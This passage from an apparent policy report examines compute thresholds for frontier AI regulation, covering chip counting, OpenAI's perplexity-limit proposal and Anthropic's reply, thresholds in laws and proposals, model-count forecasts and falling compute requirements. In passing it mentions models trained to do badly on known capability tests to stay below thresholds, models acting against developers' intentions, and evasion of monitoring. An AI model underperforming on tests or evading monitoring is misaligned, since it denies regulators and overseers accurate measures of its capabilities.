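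One remedy is to multiply speed by the number of bits. For the H100, 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits both give 1.6 × 10^16. This works as long as halving the bits doubles the speed, which may not be true of future chips. Alternatively, the regulator could choose one format for measuring hardware, as Epoch AI does with 8-bit precision. Training runs are harder to measure because developers can mix formats within a run, and someone would have to record which format each operation used.

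Adding up a stock of different chips, such as Northgate's mix of H100s and TPUs, requires a table that converts them to a common unit. The table could use each chip's rated speed, but that leaves out memory and networking, so two stocks with the same total may differ in how well they train a large model. A regulator could test chips on real workloads instead, but the results would depend on the software, and companies would argue over them. A published table of rated speeds is cruder, but buyers could use it to check before ordering whether they need a licence.

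The rule has to count rented chips for both the owner and the tenant when it decides who needs a licence. If it counted them only for the owner, Northgate would have 30,000 H100-equivalents and need no licence. If it counted them only for the tenant, a cloud company with a million chips could rent them all out and be treated as holding none. But if the regulator then adds the reports together, Northgate's 60,000 and its landlords' 30,000 become 90,000, though only 60,000 exist. Some chips could appear three times, since a cloud company may rent from another. Each report would have to identify the site and the other party to the contract so that the regulator could remove the duplicates.

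Rental periods also matter. A customer that rents 30,000 chips for one month uses as many chip-hours as one that rents 2,500 for a year, and both could do the same total amount of training, but the first could finish a large run in weeks. A rule aimed at sudden large runs should count the most chips a customer can use at one time, while a rule aimed at cumulative research should count chip-hours. Billing records already show chip-hours, but cloud companies would have to work out peak use separately.

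### Compute as a first filter

Even a perfect count of compute would be a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler write that training compute correlates with a model's loss (the error in its predictions), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect. For example, LawAI's article reports that early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

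Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer that crosses one should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine the safeguards. In general, they think cruder measures should trigger duties that are more provisional and cheaper to meet. European law on online platforms already works this way. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, whether or not anyone has shown it to be harmful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

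Both works favor compute for this limited purpose because better measures of risk are harder to use. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer that uses less compute to evade the threshold will also get a weaker model if its methods stay the same.

Holding chips is a less direct sign of danger than carrying out a large training run, because the chips may never be used for one. By Heim and Koessler's principle, a threshold on holdings should therefore trigger still lighter duties. It would be easy to justify making Northgate register its chips and report large runs, but not refusing it more chips simply because it had passed 50,000.

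Heim and Koessler do allow stronger duties in some cases. They accept precautions such as protecting a model's weights, provided the developer can drop them if tests show the model is safe enough. They also accept customer checks by large cloud providers, because a high threshold would affect only a handful of companies. The second exception could support a fairly strict licence for the five or so largest holders of compute, but probably not for the many smaller holders that ControlAI's threshold would reach.

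A licensing scheme could follow the filter principle by using the threshold only to decide who must apply, and other evidence to decide who gets a licence. But the most useful evidence, tests of the new model, does not exist when the company applies to buy the chips. The regulator would have to judge the company's security, plans and earlier models, then review the licence once the new model could be tested.

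### Companies, money and capabilities

Another option is to regulate the company as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This suits a compute licence well, since security and internal controls protect all of a company's models. Companies would also gain no advantage from dividing work among several runs or sites.

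A law would still need a way to decide which companies are large. A threshold based on total compute would cover Northgate, but it would have the counting problems described above. Revenue is easier to check, but a revenue threshold would miss a new company that raises enough money for a large cluster before it sells anything. A threshold based on research spending would cover that company, though it might also cover a carmaker with a big AI department and no interest in frontier models.

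Some laws combine a compute threshold with a financial one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above a compute threshold only if the training compute also cost more than $100 million. New York has since adopted a similar test, and California's current law adds duties for developers with high revenue. As compute gets cheaper, a cost condition keeps the law from reaching universities and small firms, but it also exempts dangerous models once they become cheap enough to train.

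The cost condition can be hard to apply. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or $125 million at $1.80 an hour. Heim and Koessler use the same hourly rate but estimate $70 million for the same run, so they must assume that each chip does much more work per hour. Only the first estimate puts the run above SB 1047's cost limit. A law with a cost condition needs to specify whether to use actual invoices or a standard price, particularly for companies that train on their own chips.

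Testing a model's capabilities would measure its danger more directly. Evaluators can run benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score, or have experts probe the model for dangerous abilities, known as red-teaming. Both methods need a finished or partly trained model. Either can miss an ability the model has, and a developer that wants to stay below a threshold can train the model to do badly on a known test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using capability tests on models that have already crossed a compute threshold, as does LawAI's article.

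Epoch AI publishes an index that places models on a single capability scale, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale has points that represent the same amount of improvement everywhere. This may not matter much for a simple threshold, because the regulator only has to know whether a model is above or below it. It matters more for a limit on how fast capabilities may grow each year, which needs a scale with equal steps.

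### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring models in a different way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is its average error on a test text of N tokens:

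loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity. Lower values are better. A model with a loss of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

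Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go beyond one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would take account of better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who saw this as the limit's main advantage.

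Losses are difficult to compare between companies, though, because companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token lower. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total error of 1,170. If one company divides the text into 1,300 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other uses 1,950 tokens, its loss is 0.60, so only the second company appears to have passed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the error by the number of characters would solve this, but both companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

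Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and feedback to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a combined capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

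OpenAI's data support this criticism. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all the progress between them, which came mainly from later training and reasoning. Compute thresholds that count only pretraining have the same problem. Heim and Koessler recommended that approach in 2024, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that pretraining was losing its central role. Pretraining has since regained some of that role, as OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A threshold on total chips does not depend on which stage matters more, because it covers the hardware for both.

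Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by adjusting the training method, without weakening the finished model, whereas using less compute would weaken it. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the reply also warns that companies could spend the time at the limit finding better training methods.

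Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These cover more of what people worry about, but a regulator could not use any of them to decide whether Northgate may buy its next 10,000 chips, because they describe models that already exist. They could be conditions for continuing to use the chips. A developer that reached a limit might keep all its chips to serve customers and do safety research while it waited for permission to train a stronger model, and the regulator would then have to check how the developer was using them.

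## Where thresholds have been set and whom they catch

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on the number of operations in a single training run. The laws in force at the end of 2026 set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Published proposals range more widely, from requiring international approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP to banning runs above 10^27 FLOP.

### Thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110 set two main thresholds in October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Anyone with a large enough cluster had to report its location and computing power. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes such a cluster as a single data centre with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical maximum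 speed of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed with 16-bit numbers. The order did not specify a number format, so 50,000 would have been enough with 8-bit numbers.

By Epoch AI's figures, no site in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents until about September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the cluster rule barely had time to apply to anyone. The rule also covered only chips in one data centre, and Harned points to DiPaCo, a Google method for training a model on computers that are far apart, as the kind of advance that could let a developer avoid it. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same speed and networking figures but dropped the single-site condition.

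The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission can change the figure as technology improves. It can also use benchmarks and other evidence to apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

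California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Every developer above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus on safety frameworks is emerging from these two laws, Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before training a model or buying chips.

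### Proposed thresholds

When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal framework that would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI R&D. These companies would have to publish test results, hire an independent evaluator and secure their whole development environment. The government could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

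A California bill from December 2026 combines the two kinds of test in a similar way. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier R&D in the past twelve months. Its main purpose is to slow these developers by limiting how they use their compute for research.

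Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would set absolute caps. His example in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human would ban training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP or running one at more than 10^20 FLOP/s until countries agree to lift the caps. Below those caps, developers would have to register any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and fast-networked clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

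The strictest thresholds come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

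The table compares these thresholds, ControlAI's and the 1,000-chip licence from 2023 by number of H100s. For a threshold in FLOP, it gives the number that would reach it in ninety days at 40% utilisation. For a threshold in FLOP/s, it gives the number with that combined peak speed. The last column shows how long the same H100s would take to perform 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What it triggers | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
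|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human, training cap | 10^27 FLOP | Ban | 320,000 | 9 |
| Keep the Future Human, running cap | 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban | 100,000 | 29 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10^20 FLOP/s | Report | 100,000 | 29 |
| Executive Order 14110, training (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Report | 32,000 | 90 |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information, incident reports | 32,000 | 90 |
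| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Tests, risk reduction, security | 3,200 | 900 |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP and a financial test | Independent evaluation, security, possible block on release | 3,200 | 900 |
| ControlAI, training | 10^25 FLOP | Licence | 3,200 | 900 |
| Keep the Future Human, registration | 10^25 FLOP | Registration | 3,200 | 900 |
| 2023 licence memo | 1,000 chips | Licence | 1,000 | 2,900 |
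| Keep the Future Human, clusters | 10^18 FLOP/s | Remote permission | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| Scher and colleagues, training ban | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 320 | 9,000 |
| ControlAI, hardware | 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence | 100 | 29,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, further training | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | 32 | 90,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring | 16 | 180,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, approval | 10^22 FLOP | Approval | 3 | 900,000 |

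Northgate, the invented developer with 60,000 H100-equivalents, would have had nothing to report under Biden's order. Its largest cluster is too slow to meet the order's threshold, and its ninety-day training run falls just short of 10^26 FLOP, which also puts it outside the state laws. The AI Act would apply if Northgate sold its model in Europe. Northgate would need licences under both ControlAI's proposal and the 2023 memo, and the MIRI treaty would ban its training run.

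Whether Anthropic's framework would cover Northgate depends on how Northgate's accountants treat the chips. If they count the whole $1.02 billion purchase as R&D in the year Northgate pays for it, the company exceeds the $1 billion threshold. If they spread the cost over four years, the chips and the rent for Northgate's experiments come to about $570 million a year, and whether the company reaches the threshold would depend on salaries and other costs.

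Some developers could build a capable system without crossing any of the higher thresholds. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available models so that each could draw on the others' answers. The combination beat GPT-4o on a test of instruction following, though each model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A company could also train a large model outside Europe and never sell it in Europe, but use it to help train a smaller model, below 10^25 FLOP, for the European market. This technique is called distillation. Aguirre's counting rule would prevent this workaround by adding the large model's training compute to the small one's.

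### Reasons for strict and lenient thresholds

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or knows how much compute would produce a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues consider a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. They did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved.

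The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to slow any secret violation. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Few individuals would own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, but a single rack of newer Nvidia hardware exceeds the limit. To stop owners from dividing a cluster on paper, the treaty would count chips together if they are in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work on the same job.

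Thresholds this strict would burden many developers. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would affect many more people, because a run of that size costs about $12,500 at $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, which a university laboratory could afford. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend in person and approve the run in writing. The treaty allows exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, but researchers would still wait a long time unless the inspectorate were very large.

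Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures should trigger light duties suggests pairing low thresholds with light duties and high thresholds with heavy ones. Aguirre roughly does this, with registration at 10^25 and a ban at 10^27. Across the whole table, though, the pattern is closer to the reverse. Biden's order required only reports and had some of the highest thresholds, while the MIRI treaty has the lowest thresholds and bans what exceeds them. The treaty's drafters are much more worried than the officials who wrote the order. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and at that level of risk, banning many harmless models can seem justified.

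The case for a high threshold with light duties rests partly on uncertainty about the risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, chief executive Dario Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules and compares powerful models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests. This explains why Anthropic's framework has heavier duties than SB 53, but it does not by itself explain the lower compute threshold. Anthropic's earlier worry about missing powerful models better explains that.

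A high cap can also become strict as models use more compute. When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 2025, no model with a public compute estimate had reached it. Leading models are now at about that level, according to a figure that became central to the dispute over Anthropic's proposal.

### How many models will cross 10^25 and 10^26

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started by estimating how fast the total compute available for AI would grow. Historical data suggested 6.3-fold a year, and a detailed forecast by another researcher suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight as the first, which produced an estimate of about 4.1-fold a year.

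Next they estimated that training models for release would take 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models in one size range received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth their size. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

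The number of large models also depends on how much of the year's training compute the largest one uses. There can be at most two models of that size if it uses half, and up to twenty if it uses a twentieth. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying this share between about 5% and 50% along with the other uncertain figures. The table shows the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

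| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Under the median forecast, a regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have more new models to oversee each year, rising from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute would stay much steadier, at about 14 to 16 a year.

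Kumar and Manning tested their method by reproducing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. But they had used data from those years to build the method, so later counts are a better test. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 were released in the previous two months. At that rate, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast but within the range.

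The April 2025 count is now twenty months old, so it is little help in judging the forecasts for 2026 and later. The forecasts may be too low because they rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser-known ones. The omission matters less near the frontier, where most models are notable.

A law could cover more or fewer models than the number above its threshold. The AI Act does not apply to a model available only in China, and it may exclude models that only generate images or video, but it could apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning count models rather than developers, and a few companies release many of the largest models, so a regulator overseeing 165 models might deal with far fewer companies.

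### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

In autumn 2026 Anthropic argued publicly over its threshold with David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. Sacks already opposed the company's plans for testing models before release. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quoted his warning that approvals would "create long queues" and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. He also argued that frontier AI was too powerful to leave in a few hands.

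Debate turned to the compute threshold in October, when a draft bill leaked. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that would put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The text did not name its author, but Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices as a version of its framework in legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

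In a response titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation, Sacks said that leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. He argued that because compliance has fixed costs, small developers would find it harder to pay for than large ones, and the rules could strengthen the companies that already lead.

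Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate from Epoch AI, used fifty times as much, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2026. A startup can afford to cross it. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million to $10 million, and the H100 assumptions used earlier give about $12.5 million.

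However, Anthropic's June framework exempts such a startup through a financial test. A company that spends $12.5 million on a training run, and perhaps several times that on staff and experiments, is far below $1 billion in R&D or $500 million in AI revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the framework would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. That list may be too short, since Amazon and Microsoft would also qualify if they trained a model above the threshold, but both can pay for an evaluator. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggested a similar spending test.

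The leaked bill is more open to Sacks's objection than the framework. It has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, but its basic definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of revenue. The burden on a startup would depend on the lower tier's duties. If they resemble California's, which require a report on each new model and notice of serious incidents, the burden would be modest. Regular outside evaluations would be much harder for a company with thirty employees to manage.

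The bill adds the compute from a model's original training to that from later fine-tuning or other material changes, which could widen its reach. Many startups build products by fine-tuning an open model that someone else trained. If a court decided that such a startup had "trained" a model above 10^25 FLOP, the startup could become a frontier developer by spending a few hundred dollars on compute. Congress could prevent this by counting only the compute a company adds itself or by setting a separate threshold for modifications, as the MIRI treaty does.

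Advocates of stronger safety rules criticized the same bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that a court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department when deciding whether to block a model. The bill would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would thus replace two state thresholds of 10^26 with a federal threshold of 10^25, but developers could still face weaker oversight than the states might impose in future.

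Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 or 10^27 could also meet Sacks's concern. That would exempt most startups for a while, but it would also exempt large companies that get dangerous capabilities from smaller training runs. The financial test protects startups without exempting those large companies. With that test in place, the 10^25 threshold mainly excludes rich companies that do not train large models.

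The financial test can also miss companies that train large models. At $125 million per run, a well-funded company with little revenue could complete seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP while spending less than $1 billion on compute. If its other research costs were low enough, it would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, even though each model would be large enough for California's law.

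## Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning over time

A law can keep its threshold at 10^26 FLOP for years, but what a developer can do with that much compute keeps changing. Better methods let a smaller run produce an equally capable model, and cheaper chips let more people afford the run. More of a model's capability also comes from work done after pretraining, and many thresholds exclude the compute used for that work.

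### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. The name is slightly misleading because much of the fall may come from better data, such as filtered or synthetic text instead of raw web pages.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta had used the same methods at different sizes, so the differences show what extra compute achieves by itself:

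capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from compute, and b rises as methods improve. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on k. The k values from two of the three Llama families give a factor of four or five, and the value from the third gives twenty.

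*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an older estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, that the requirement halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) includes later training, and its best guess is that the requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Anson Ho, who wrote it, also led the Llama study, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

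MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest training run that reached each capability level between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed to reach a given level fell at a median rate of sixteenfold a year and a weighted average of about sixtyfold, though the author expects about twentyfold in future. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable, and the rates for individual capability levels range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed to reach one benchmark score would fall thirteenfold over the following year.

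Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At Epoch AI's best guess, it falls by a factor of 1,000 over the same period. The last column of the table gives the number of H100s needed to finish the training run in ninety days at 40% utilisation, about 32,000 today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Equivalent run in three years | H100s needed |
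|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,000 |
| 2.8× | Halving every eight months | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,400 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^23 FLOP | 32 |
| 20× | MIRI, author's expectation | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1, for 23 days |

The higher rates may not hold for three years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers, the design nearly all language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more in larger runs, so some of the apparent progress may come from runs getting larger. Epoch AI notes that the paper's results imply that efficiency grows only 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. However, the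 paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and did not test better data or later training. Even at that rate, a run three years later would need only about one-eleventh of the compute to reach the same capability.

### Cheaper chips and scattered training

Cheaper chips let more developers pay for a model's training, even though the model still needs the same number of operations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3-fold. At those rates, a 10^26 FLOP run that costs $125 million today would cost between $37 million and $57 million in three years.

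Laws with a cost condition would soon exempt a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, sets the condition at $100 million of training compute, and within about a year such a run would cost too little to qualify. The dollar figure would then be the real threshold, and the amount of compute allowed under it would grow every year as compute gets cheaper.

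Newer training methods also weaken a threshold for a single site, because they need far less communication between groups of chips. Conventional training needs very fast connections between all the chips. With the newer methods, each group trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the groups merge their changes.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that lets groups of chips continue without waiting for one another. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, using sixteen groups instead of one raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. Large developers therefore have a commercial reason to adopt such methods even if no law limits the size of a site.

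Spreading a training run over several sites may also add little cost or time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres and at most five days to a 100-day run.

Training over the ordinary internet is harder. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and compressed its updates more than 146-fold before sending them. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, but did slightly worse on most of the other tests. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token,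 the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) found that decentralized training runs had been growing about twentyfold a year but were still about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier. It concluded that they probably would not catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. A rule aimed at the frontier therefore doesn't need to cover these runs yet, but a rule aimed at a fixed capability does. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B would match today's 10^26 FLOP model in a little over two years, though the inefficiency of internet training would delay that somewhat.

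### Reasoning and distillation

Developers can also improve a base model with reinforcement learning, or let it reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Another Epoch AI analysis found that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as if they had been trained with roughly ten times the compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a non-reasoning model trained with 10^26, although it would use more compute for each answer.

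The extra compute needed per answer is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates this from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, by this method, the compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls about 3.2-fold a year. A threshold on training compute does not account for how long a user will later let a model reason. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, that dangerous uses might still need so much inference that they could only happen on large clusters, which a government may already be monitoring.

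When a small model is distilled, meaning that it learns from a larger model's outputs, the usual count of training compute covers only the small model and leaves out most of the compute that produced the capability. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and found sixfold progress a year, while the MIRI analysis included them and found at least sixteenfold. The gap is a rough sign of distillation's effect on recent models, but the two analyses also used different benchmarks and periods, so distillation may explain only part of it.

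Some laws already try to account for distillation. The RAISE Act also covers models distilled from a model above its thresholds, as would a similar bill in Arizona. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, though its list of examples doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher model. An exemption for small models, like the one in California's SB 27, becomes riskier as distillation improves.

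### Thresholds for the frontier and for a known danger

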